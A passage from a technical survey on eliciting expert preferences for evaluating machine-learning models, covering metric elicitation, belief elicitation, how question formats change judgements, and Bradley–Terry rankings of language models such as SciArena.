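The match rates ranged from 73% to 100%, and nine of the ten were above 85%. Overall, the metrics predicted 136 of the 150 choices in the test comparisons (91%).

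A person whose metric is 0.141 TN + 0.859 TP weights TP 6.1 times as heavily as TN, so they would accept about six false alarms to catch one more cancer. The final interval for the TN weight was 0.125 to 0.156, which allows any ratio between 5.4 and 7. For the two people with a TN weight of 0.031, the same tolerance allows any ratio from about 20 to 63, so the method is much less precise for people who care overwhelmingly about missed cancers.

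The ratio of six also applies to numbers of patients, not to percentages within each group. In a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, healthy people outnumber those with cancer by 99 to 1. Someone with this metric should then value clearing one more percent of the healthy people about 16 times as much as finding one more percent of the cancers. Some participants said that seeing the percentage of cancers found would have helped, and Ali and colleagues recommend adding it. This could change people's answers if they read the two percentages as though the groups were the same size.

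The match rates sound high, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline to compare them with. A crude rule that always predicted "this person will choose the test that misses fewer cancers" would have done quite well. Suppose the test thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider a person with a weight of 0.141. In about 74% of random pairs (0.859²), both thresholds are above 0.141, and the person's metric gives a better score to the test with the lower threshold, which never misses more cancers than the other. The rule would be right in all of those pairs and in some of the rest. Much of the 91% may therefore come from everyone's dislike of missed cancers, with little contribution from the exact weights.

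In interviews afterwards, every participant could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two charts was easier than giving a number. Ali and colleagues take this as further support for the method, but it shows only that the direct question is hard, not that the comparisons gave a better answer. A person who can't choose between five times and fifty times may have no settled ratio to discover. Asking each participant for a rough guess and testing it on the same 15 comparisons would help to show whether participants have a ratio they can't state or no settled ratio at all. Ali and colleagues propose to collect such guesses in future.

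These participants were also not the experts the method is intended for. The interview asked which system they would prefer their doctor to use, so they were choosing as patients. An oncologist who has seen the harm from unnecessary biopsies might choose differently.

### Showing cases instead of counts

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, want to find out how much imprecision a person will accept from a classifier that may give several answers at once, such as "shirt or coat" for a photograph. A longer list of answers is more likely to contain the truth but is less useful. They doubt that people who don't work with classifiers can compare tables of proportions, so they would show them a handful of real cases instead.

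In their formula, a correct single answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and a pair that contains the truth is worth (θ + 1)/4. The unknown θ lies between 1 and 3, so such a pair is worth between 0.5 and 1. To test whether θ is above 2, the program looks for cases on which someone with θ = 2 would be indifferent between two classifiers. Four cases can be enough. Suppose one classifier gives single answers and gets three right, scoring 3, while the other always gives a pair containing the truth, scoring 4 × 0.75 = 3. A user who prefers the second classifier must have a θ above 2, and the program halves the interval as before.

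In simulations on six datasets, each question needed 4 to 12 cases, and five questions used 32 to 42 in total. The user was a program with θ set to 1.4, so the result shows that the arithmetic works. When people compare real cases instead of tables, they may have preferences that a formula based on the length of the list leaves out. As Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out, a person may prefer three kinds of vehicle to "car or animal" when the truth is a car, although the second list is shorter. They may also prefer a vague wrong answer to a confident one because the vagueness is a warning.

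Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, showed cases to crowdworkers rather than experts. In December 2022 they recruited 1,100 people in the United States and kept 837. Most of those removed had failed attention checks. Each question listed ten job applicants with their race, their level of expertise and whether they had been hired, followed by the predictions of two invented models, which differed on only two applicants. Each participant answered 20 questions, choosing the model they thought was better each time.

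Yokota and Nakao assumed that a model's appeal is a weighted sum of seven metrics, four for performance and three for fairness, and that the chance of choosing it rises smoothly with its advantage. This method tolerates an occasional slip on an easy question better than a halving search does. They fitted the seven weights to each person's choices, then sorted people into five clusters with different priorities. The clusters deserve some caution because 20 yes-or-no answers are not many for estimating seven weights, especially when the metrics overlap. Correctly predicting one more hire raises both a model's accuracy and its sensitivity, so it is hard to tell from the answers which of these the participant cared about. A clustering program will also divide people into five groups even if they don't fall into five distinct types.

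### More classes, groups and costs

A test that sorts tumours into benign, slow-growing and aggressive needs a weight for each type. The method handles this case by searching for one weight at a time, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes. In the basic version, the expert weighs only how often the classifier is right about each type, so calling an aggressive tumour benign counts the same as calling it slow-growing. Distinguishing between these two mistakes requires more weights and more questions.

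Some metrics don't trade errors at a fixed rate. The F1 score, for instance, divides the true positives by a total that depends on the errors. Hiranandani and colleagues can elicit metrics of this kind, but they need a second search for the worst classifier. The expert has to compare systems that flag low-risk patients and clear high-risk ones, and say which is worse, which a physician has had no reason to think about. The elicited weights can also be wrong. In one simulation on a physics dataset of 19,020 cases, the true weights in the numerator were 0.60 and 0.40, and the method returned 0.16 and 0.84. The two metrics were still roughly proportional across the classifiers tested, so the elicited one could be used to pick a model, but its weights can't be read as the expert's values.

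Fairness between groups needs a curved metric too. Suppose one classifier finds 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women, and another finds 80% of each. A metric that adds up the two percentages scores them equally. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, include squared differences between groups, which penalise the first classifier and not the second. Their metric for k classes is

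φ(r) = aᵀr + ½ rᵀBr,

where r lists the share of each class that the classifier gets right, a holds ordinary weights, and the matrix B holds the weights on squares and products.

A curve is nearly straight over a small region, so they run the linear search close to one point to find the slope there. They repeat this at other points and work out B from how the slope changes. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, which they show is close to the minimum. But once the overall scale is fixed, there are 8 unknown weights for three classes and 64 for ten. If each took 20 comparisons, as the single weight did in the cancer study, the expert would face about 160 or 1,280 questions.

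The questions are also harder to answer. The two classifiers must be nearly alike to stay in a region where the curve looks straight, and under the noise assumption the expert may get such close comparisons wrong. The first region surrounds the results of random guessing, so the expert begins by choosing between two systems that both perform about as well as random guessing. For fairness, the expert must also read the results for every group, which means 12 percentages per question with two groups and three classes.

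The method finds the weights on errors, the weights on gaps between groups and the trade-off between them, which Mei lacked. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, suggests that a group of ethicists could answer the questions. The tests of the quadratic method used simulated experts.

A model's price and response time can enter the metric in the same way. A confusion matrix leaves out both, so Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, add a weight for each such attribute and search for its value relative to the accuracy on one class. On synthetic data, they recovered the weights almost exactly, using 120 questions for two classes with two attributes and 200 for three of each. Those counts are for a tolerance of 0.001; at 0.05, the searches would take 60 and 100 questions. The method needs each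 attribute to trade off against accuracy, because if the cheapest model is also the most accurate, no comparison will reveal how much the expert would pay for accuracy.

### Eliciting what an expert believes

Metric elicitation takes the probabilities from a trained model and asks the expert only about values. Sometimes there is too little data to estimate the probabilities, and the developer needs the expert's beliefs about the world. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) tries to recover these beliefs from rankings, as a belief density that gives how likely the expert thinks every combination of several variables is. A developer could use this density as the starting point for a statistical model, before any data come in.

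People are bad at stating how strongly two variables go together, but they can often say which of several examples is more plausible. The expert therefore sees, say, five made-up houses, each with a number of rooms, an age and a price, and ranks them from most to least likely. Mikkola and colleagues assume that the expert ranks by

log p(x) + noise,

where p(x) is their belief density at house x and the noise varies from one judgement to the next. A normalizing flow then represents p. This is a neural network that stretches and bends a simple bell-shaped distribution into a complicated one. Each step is reversible, so a computer can calculate the density at any point.

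Noise in the expert's answers helps us infer the density. An expert who always ranked the houses the same way would reveal only their order by probability, and infinitely many densities give the same order. If the expert sometimes reverses two houses but never reverses two others, the second pair must be further apart in probability. However, the inferred density depends on how much noise we assume. If the expert is more erratic than assumed, the density will come out too flat.

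A flexible network trained on a few rankings also tends to concentrate all its probability on a few points or place it in regions that no question covered. Mikkola and colleagues counter this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards density at the top-ranked examples. In a simulation with 20 variables and 2,000 rankings of five, the flow's error for single variables was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 for a method that assumed separate bell curves. On data about abalone, a shellfish, the flow was slightly worse than the bell-curve method by that measure (0.29 against 0.26) but better on the distribution as a whole. Pairwise comparisons carry less information than rankings. In one test with 100 questions, the flow was about four times as far from the true density with pairs as with rankings of five.

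The experts in these tests were simulated, except for one language model, Claude 3 Haiku, which ranked Californian housing districts 220 times. The elicited density resembled the real housing data on several variables, which is encouraging. But the model's "true" beliefs are unknown, and the dataset is public and may have been in its training data. A human expert would be unlikely to complete hundreds of rankings, let alone 2,000.

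### Whether error counts are enough

All versions of metric elicitation assume that an expert can judge a classifier from a few measurements alone. In the basic version, the confusion matrix is the only measurement, and the 2019 paper by Hiranandani and colleagues explicitly sets aside model complexity and interpretability. The assumption probably doesn't hold in general. A physician who rejects a model because it treats asthma as protective is judging the model's form, and would reject it even if its confusion matrix were identical to a better model's.

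The matrix also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Two tests may each miss five cancers in 1,000 patients, but if one of them misses the aggressive tumours, any oncologist would prefer the other. How much an error matters can also depend on how many there are. A clinic with room for 50 biopsies a week can handle the 40th false alarm more easily than the 60th. The halving search can still find the preferred threshold in this last case, as long as the expert's preference rises to a single peak and then falls. The weight then describes the expert's trade-off near that threshold, and the clinic shouldn't use it to judge a classifier with far more false alarms.

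The study by Ali and colleagues can't test the assumption, since the participants saw only the confusion matrices. Their comments suggest they would have used other information if they had been given it. Several said the choices would have been easier with a description of what each error means for a patient, such as its financial cost or emotional effect.

A simple, direct test would be to show physicians pairs of models that have the same confusion matrix but differ in their curves, their prices or the kinds of patient they miss, and ask which they prefer. If the physicians consistently favoured one model in a pair, error counts would not be enough to explain their preferences, and researchers could measure the strength of the effect by how many extra errors the physicians would tolerate to keep that model.

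The assumption is most plausible when the hospital has already chosen a risk model and only has to set its threshold. Every option then has the same form, price and speed, and lowering the threshold only adds patients to those already flagged. With the HLH models, the choice is between different kinds of model. An elicited weight could show whether the forest or the boosting models make less harmful errors, but a physician would still want to look at the clotting curves before deciding.

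## How the form of the question changes the answer

In metric elicitation, experts only compare classifiers. When they judge a language model's answers, a developer can ask them to pick the better of two, rank several, name the best and worst of a set, or score each answer alone. Some of these forms reveal more than others for the same effort, and the form can change which model the experts favour.

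### Four ways to ask

When answers are long, reading takes most of the expert's time, so information per answer read is a rough substitute for information per minute. The table gives upper limits on information per answer read, in bits, where one bit is the most a yes-or-no reply can convey.

| Form | What the expert does | Possible replies | Bits per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | Picks the better of two answers | 2 | 0.5 |
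| Best and worst | Picks the best and worst of four | 12 | 0.9 |
| Full ranking | Puts four answers in order | 24 | 1.1 |
| Absolute rating | Scores one answer from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |

Choosing between two answers is the easiest task, but comparing four answers in every possible pair takes six choices, and the expert sees each answer three times. This repetition can reveal inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking would hide the inconsistency because the expert has to put the three answers in some order.

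A full ranking of four answers settles all six pairs at once, which helps explain why rankings of five did so much better than pairs in the simulations by Mikkola and colleagues. But the expert has to keep several answers in mind, and the table leaves out the time spent going back and forth between them. The order of the answers on the screen may also affect the result. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), an automated grader (a language model that judges outputs in place of a person) ranked 96 sets of four answers, then ranked them again with the answers shown in reverse order. The second time, it picked a different winner in 42 sets and gave a different ranking in 70. The test was not repeated with the answers in the same order, so some of these changes may be random.

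When an expert compares four answers, naming only the best and worst gives the order of five of the six pairs. The expert doesn't have to order the middle two, which may differ only slightly, but the reply doesn't show whether the best answer is excellent or merely the least bad.

The figure for absolute rating is too high in practice, because it assumes that experts use all seven scores equally often. Bansal, Dang and Grover found in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) that people scored about 80% of a chatbot's answers above 4, and that two answers to the same request had equal ratings in 41% of pairs. Rating answers is still cheaper than comparing them. At the prices Bansal and colleagues paid for an automated grader, scoring five answers cost about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs in both orders cost about 13 cents.

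### What a comparison gains and what it hides

The main argument for comparison is that experts don't need a shared scale. A harsh physician and a lenient one can agree that one answer is better without agreeing on what a score of 3 means. In the mental-health study, Rater C gave almost every response a 2 for boundaries, so the scores hardly separated the responses. Asking Rater C to choose between two responses might have shown a difference.

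Automated graders have a similar problem with ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two graders gave average scores of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested two graders on 300 situations with six candidate answers each. The graders' judgments of how much better one candidate was than another correlated at 0.36 when they scored answers separately and at 0.71 when they compared them directly. Accuracy against the majority of human rankings rose much less, from between 0.63 and 0.69 with separate scores to 0.73 with direct comparison.

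High agreement on comparisons can also come from easy pairs. Participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) judged which of two captions fitted its image better. They agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85, but many of the pairs contained one very good caption and one very bad one. An expert choosing between two strong candidate models will see few pairs like that.

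A comparison also doesn't show whether both answers are bad. Suppose a patient describes chest pain and both answers omit the advice to call an ambulance. The physician picks the clearer one, and developers see only that it won. If they train on such preferences, they reward clear writing without learning that both answers were dangerous.

The other objection is that a single verdict merges several criteria. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people agreed that answer A was more cautious and answer B more direct, yet two preferred A overall and five preferred B. The overall vote alone would not show that they saw the same differences but weighed them differently.

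Asking experts about each criterion separately helps. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts, once for following instructions and once for quality of writing. An automated grader agreed with the reviewer on 63% of pairs for instructions but only 40% for writing. The grader was somewhat useful on the first criterion and close to useless on the second, a difference that a single verdict would have hidden. Only one reviewer judged each pair, however, so the low agreement on writing may partly reflect differences in taste. Separate questions also take longer, and someone still has to weigh the criteria against each other.

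*MENLO* (2025) combined the two forms by showing automated graders both answers together but having them grade each one separately. This improved their accuracy at identifying the preferred answer by up to 18% over grading one answer at a time. Separate grades also show when both answers are poor. Physicians might not benefit as much, because the automated graders tend to score generously and physicians may not.

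### The same items in two forms

The classic evidence that the form of a question matters comes from a study of gambling decisions. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize, for example a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $35. The students chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. When students had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning, they often put a higher price on the other bet.

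Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by how people price a bet. People start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, so the prize dominates the price, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so inexperience with gambling doesn't seem to be the cause.

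Bansal and colleagues looked for the same effect in judgements of language-model outputs. People scored answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. Separately, people said which of two answers was better or called them equal. The researchers turned the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s are a tie. These preferences agreed with the direct comparisons on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Given the shares of wins and ties in each, 33% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11.

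Most disagreements between the two forms involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two forms gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both forms gave a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within comparisons by checking one person's verdicts against the combined verdicts of three others, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45). Changing the form of the question therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. In at least some cases, different people seem to have done the rating and the comparing, so the headline figure doesn't show that one person's preference depends on the form of the question.

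They also tested whether the form of the question affects which model wins. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from an automated grader, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, a randomly drawn Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison model's picks won 45.1%. When people gave ratings instead, the ratings model's picks gained 5 points over a random answer and the comparison model's picks gained 4.3.

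Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the system trained on the same form. The evidence for ratings is weak, because a gap of 0.7 points on 553 requests is well within chance. It is safer to conclude that a developer would have some reason to prefer one system based on the comparisons, but none based on the ratings.

A question can also ask people for their general priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued with what they rewarded in actual answers. Stated priorities matched people's broad judgements of the answers' qualities, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features used as proxies for those qualities. Requests about length, however, did track how much weight people gave to length. A physician who says that empathy matters most may mean it, but a developer can't infer from this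 which sentences the physician will reward.

### Constructed preferences or noisy measurement

If a person has a preference before being asked, two fair ways of asking should reveal the same one, a principle economists and psychologists call procedure invariance. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes from preference reversals that people often have no prior preference and build one while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, a physician may have no "real" preference between two answers that is independent of how the question is asked.

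The opposing view is that people have settled preferences and report them with error. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that error alone can make two forms of a question give different results. Suppose everyone in a group mildly prefers the safer of two lotteries. If choices reveal this 80% of the time and stated prices, which are noisier, reveal it 60% of the time, choices will make the group look more cautious than prices do, although nobody's preference has changed. But if preferences are stable, the answer each person gives most often must be the same in both forms.

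One analysis applied this reasoning to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent projects. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious in choices than in valuations, as the traditional account predicts. Yet in 80–90% of the experiments, the totals were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

That is weak support for stability, because even under the strictest assumptions, half of all possible combinations of the two percentages are compatible with stable preferences. The recent experiments had collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. In that test, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The test assumes that preferences and errors follow bell curves, however, and the rejections may be due to that assumption. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about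 half the groups and less cautious in the other half, which makes it hard to correct ratings with a fixed adjustment.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, construct preferences when reasonable considerations conflict, and sometimes have none at all. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. As an example of having no preference, they describe a person who rated the same exchange ("Hello" followed by an offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

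The person in that example may have held a steady opinion of the greeting and changed only how they used the scale. An unremarkable greeting could get 50 for being ordinary or 100 for having no faults. Asking the person to choose several times between the greeting and a rude reply would help show whether their opinion was unsteady or only their use of the scale had changed.

A more technical reply is that statistical models can allow for each person's errors. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the errors are skewed in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. The researchers take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as random noise. However, the scale may produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates most requests near 100 has little room to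 vary and will look consistent.

To apply the test that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend to model outputs, a developer would have the same expert judge the same pairs several times by direct choice and several times by scoring each output. If a physician usually chose A over B but usually scored B higher, ordinary random error would be an unlikely explanation. The developer would then have to decide which form was closer to the intended use. Direct choice is closer for a hospital buying one of two systems, while scoring is closer for a safety filter, which needs a score that means the same thing for every answer.

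### Ties, two bad answers and abstentions

A "tie" option lets experts avoid inventing a preference. Annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) called 39 of 96 pairs of answers equally good. Without that option, their choices on those pairs, 41% of the data, might have been close to random.

How researchers handle ties changes the results. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when a tie counted as an answer, and on about 81% after the researchers dropped every comparison that either person had called a tie, though the judges were no better. Ties are also hard to use in training, since the usual reward model learns only from a winner and a loser. Bansal and colleagues had to discard every comparison marked "equal", which was 47% of those from their automated grader.

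Forcing evaluators to choose a winner prevents ties but adds noise. The two human evaluators in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) had to pick a winner every time. Four automated graders mostly scored the answers one by one and gave equal totals on 17 to 46 of the queries, so the researchers had to ask them again with a forced choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a compromise, a scale of "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". People who answered "slightly better" reversed their preference so often three days later that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" answers.

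A tie can mean that both answers are excellent or that both are dangerous, so a developer who cares about safety needs a separate "both bad" option. That option still misses pairs in which one dangerous answer is better than the other, but asking directly whether each answer is acceptable catches them. Middle options on other scales are ambiguous too. Kraus and Kroll asked whether a question called for an opinion and counted "maybe" as halfway between yes and no. A question that everyone found borderline would then get the same average as one that split people evenly between yes and no.

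An expert who abstains hasn't said that the options are equal. In a small pilot reported in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), people read a machine-learning project's goal and results and chose its next research direction. One option was the direction the project's authors had recommended, and the other was a plausible direction from a similar paper. Participants could abstain if the context was insufficient, the options were unclear or they lacked the expertise.

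Ten people gave 108 responses on 23 pairs, including 13 abstentions (12%). Of the other 95 responses, 58 (61%) matched the authors' choice. The margin of error would be about 10 points either way if the responses were independent, but it is wider because the same few people answered repeatedly. If the 13 abstentions had been choices instead, the match rate could have been anywhere from 54% to 66%.

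Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' direction as correct, so a participant who chose the other direction may have had better judgement. Each participant also saw a pair in only one order, so a habit of picking the first option would be hard to detect.

They read the low abstention rate as a sign that people could engage with the task. The low rate might also mean that people answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically. The reasons for abstaining are useful either way, because missing context calls for a longer description, unclear options call for better wording, and missing expertise calls for a different expert.

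### Teaching people how to answer

A developer could deliberately try to influence answers through the form of the question. Every program that learns from comparisons relies on an assumed rule for how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be led to follow the assumed rule more closely.

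Participants learned that each move of a delivery vehicle on a grid loses a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared short paths of the vehicle. Under partial return, the better path is the one that collects more points. Under regret, it is the one that gives up fewer points compared with the best possible driving. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for −2 points, and another makes three moves towards the goal, for −3. The first path is better under partial return, but the second is better under regret because the first vehicle has to drive back.

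The simplest intervention showed some people each path's points and others its regret, while a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the figures, but both groups' answers fitted the corresponding rule significantly better than the control group's. This wouldn't work in practice, since a developer who could already calculate the figures wouldn't need to ask people.

Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret for themselves also worked, with ten people per group. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved newly trained participants to a different game with a spaceship and new scoring, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not. They suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. The control group's answers were also fairly close to the regret rule, so regret training had less room to make a difference.

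Changing only the wording had smaller effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the change could be due to chance. In a version with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage a third rule, based on how good the vehicle's prospects were at the end of the path, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

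Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express preferences without changing the underlying values. This is plausible in their experiments, because the researchers set the values and told everyone what a coin was worth. A physician judging a chatbot brings their own values, so the distinction is less clear. Suppose one chatbot guesses the right diagnosis and another asks the right questions but reaches the wrong one. "Which had the better outcome?" and "Which showed better judgement?" are both reasonable questions, and a physician can answer them differently without making an error or changing their mind. The second wording corrects the measurement if the developer wants to know about judgement, but if the developer picks it only because the program assumes that physicians compare judgement, the data will omit the physician's concern about outcomes.

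Following the rule more closely doesn't guarantee a better result either. Participants trained in the partial return rule followed it much more closely than the control group, yet the program learned comparatively poor values from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, because even when people follow it, their answers can fit more than one set of values. They could discover this in the grid task because they knew the true scoring. A developer working with physicians has no true scoring to check against, but can at least ask some of them the neutral question and see whether their answers favour a different model.

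## Turning comparisons of outputs into a ranking of models

Once experts have compared many pairs of answers, a developer must then work out which model they prefer. Ranking models by their share of wins is unfair, because a model that was mostly compared with weak models will look better than an equally good one that was compared with strong models. The usual solution is to give each model a score, chosen so that the scores together best fit the results of the comparisons.

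### From scores to win rates

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives model i a score s_i and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. The chance that i beats j should be 50% when the scores are equal and approach 100% as i pulls ahead. The two models' chances must also add up to 100%. The logistic function meets these requirements:

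P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Rearranging gives

ln[ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = s_i − s_j,

so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. An older model, from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, gets a very similar curve by assuming that a judge's impression of each item varies from moment to moment along a bell curve.

Suppose model A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. A's score is then ln(70/30) = 0.85 above B's, and B's is ln(60/40) = 0.41 above C's. A is therefore 1.25 ahead of C and should beat it about 78% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's model also predicts 78%. Leaderboards usually multiply the scores by about 174 to convert them to Elo points, a unit from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A then leads B by 147 points, and B leads C by 70.

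Suppose experts compare A with C 100 times, and A wins only 50. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, luck would produce a result this far from its prediction only about once in 2,000 tries. More likely, one score per model can't describe these experts' choices. Perhaps A beats B on accuracy, but C's explanations are so clear that experts give accuracy less weight when comparing A with C.

The fitting program will return scores anyway. Fitted to all 300 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives B and C equal scores, even though B beat C more often, and predicts that A beats each of them 60% of the time. Every predicted win rate differs from the observed rate by ten percentage points. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If A and C had been compared 300 times, still with an even split, the fit would rank C above B. Developers should therefore check the predicted win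 rates against the observed ones before they trust a ranking.

### A ranking from researchers' votes

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that ranked language models in this way. Researchers asked questions about the scientific literature and voted between two answers with citations. By January 2026 the site had 47 models and 20,832 votes. An update to Ai2's launch post, *SciArena* (2025), gives 15 July 2026 as the voting site's closing date, though the data remain public.

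For each question, a program searched for relevant papers and gave the same 30 excerpts to two randomly chosen models. The models had to write plain text without bold type or bullet points, and another language model converted the citations to one format. The voter then chose the first answer, the second answer, "tie" or "both bad".

The initial voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. All were doctoral or other graduate students, so "expert" here means someone early in a research career. They mostly repeated their verdicts when asked again at least two weeks later. Members of the public could also vote, subject to a check for anomalous voting. Voters chose the first answer 9,107 times and the second 9,392 times, so an answer's position had little effect overall.

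Zhao and colleagues turned each vote into a row of numbers, with 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all the others. They then used logistic regression to find the scores that made the recorded votes most probable. By contrast, the chess version of Elo adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for people, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a language model does not change, so it is better to fit all the votes at once.

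The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, but voters declared 1,746. Zhao and colleagues entered every vote twice and counted a tie as one win for each side. A record of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties thus becomes 60 to 40, which shrinks the gap between the two models' scores from 0.51 without the ties to 0.41. This is reasonable, since a tie suggests that the two answers are close in quality. But the scores can't reflect that both answers were bad, as voters said in 587 cases, because the predicted win rates depend only on the differences between scores. A model can therefore rank first even if researchers consider its answers poor.

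Zhao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitted the scores again. They did this 100 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval. The draws should come from the original votes, since drawing from the doubled ones would make the intervals about 30% too narrow.

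The table shows the top four models in January 2026 and the bottom one. The last column follows from the scores.

| Model | Comparisons | Elo score | Predicted chance of beating o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,076 | 1151 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 341 | 1126 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 357 | 1123 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 215 | 1086 | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,112 | 830 | 14% |

The gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 has a margin of error of roughly 40 points either way, estimated from the number of comparisons. Their order could easily be due to chance, but the gap between o3 and Llama 4 Scout is too large for that.

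### Adding terms for length and citations

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or has many citations, so Zhao and colleagues also fitted an extended model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j + γz)).

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and γ is the strength of its effect. The regression estimates γ together with the scores, so two models can be compared as if their answers were equally long. The published ranking uses the plain scores, and the extended fit measures the influence of style.

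The next table compares the estimates with those from Search Arena, a similar site for general questions to models that search the web.

| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict the text | −0.154 | 0.27 |

If two models are otherwise equal, one unit of extra length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 53.5% on SciArena and to 58% on Search Arena. Search Arena's users rewarded bad citations almost as much as good ones, while SciArena's researchers penalised bad citations (last row). The SciArena figures for good and bad citations come from 3,000 votes and include any mistakes made by o4-mini, the language model that decided which citations supported the text.

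Zhao and colleagues conclude that their votes have less length bias and are more reliable. The comparison between sites is only rough, because a coefficient depends on how each team scales the feature. More importantly, length partly reflects content. When Zhao and colleagues read 200 votes involving o3, they found that its answers covered more material and explained the cited papers in more detail. If researchers prefer long answers because they contain more, removing the effect of length takes away credit that a model deserves. The coefficient can't show whether researchers prefer length itself or the added content. An experiment could test this by padding some answers without adding content and checking whether they win more often.

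### Asking fewer questions

Comparing every pair among m items takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten models and 1,081 for SciArena's 47. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need many of these pairs, because it can estimate the gap between A and C from their comparisons with B. But every model must have beaten and lost to every other model, directly or through a chain of other models. A model that has never lost, for example, has no finite best-fitting score.

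Adaptive selection saves more by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The program fits scores to the votes so far, then selects the pair whose comparison should be most informative, usually one with similar scores. If one model wins with probability p, the information a vote gives about the gap in scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so one vote on the even pair gives as much information as nearly three on the lopsided one. A Swiss tournament, as used in chess, applies the same idea by pairing items with similar records in each round.

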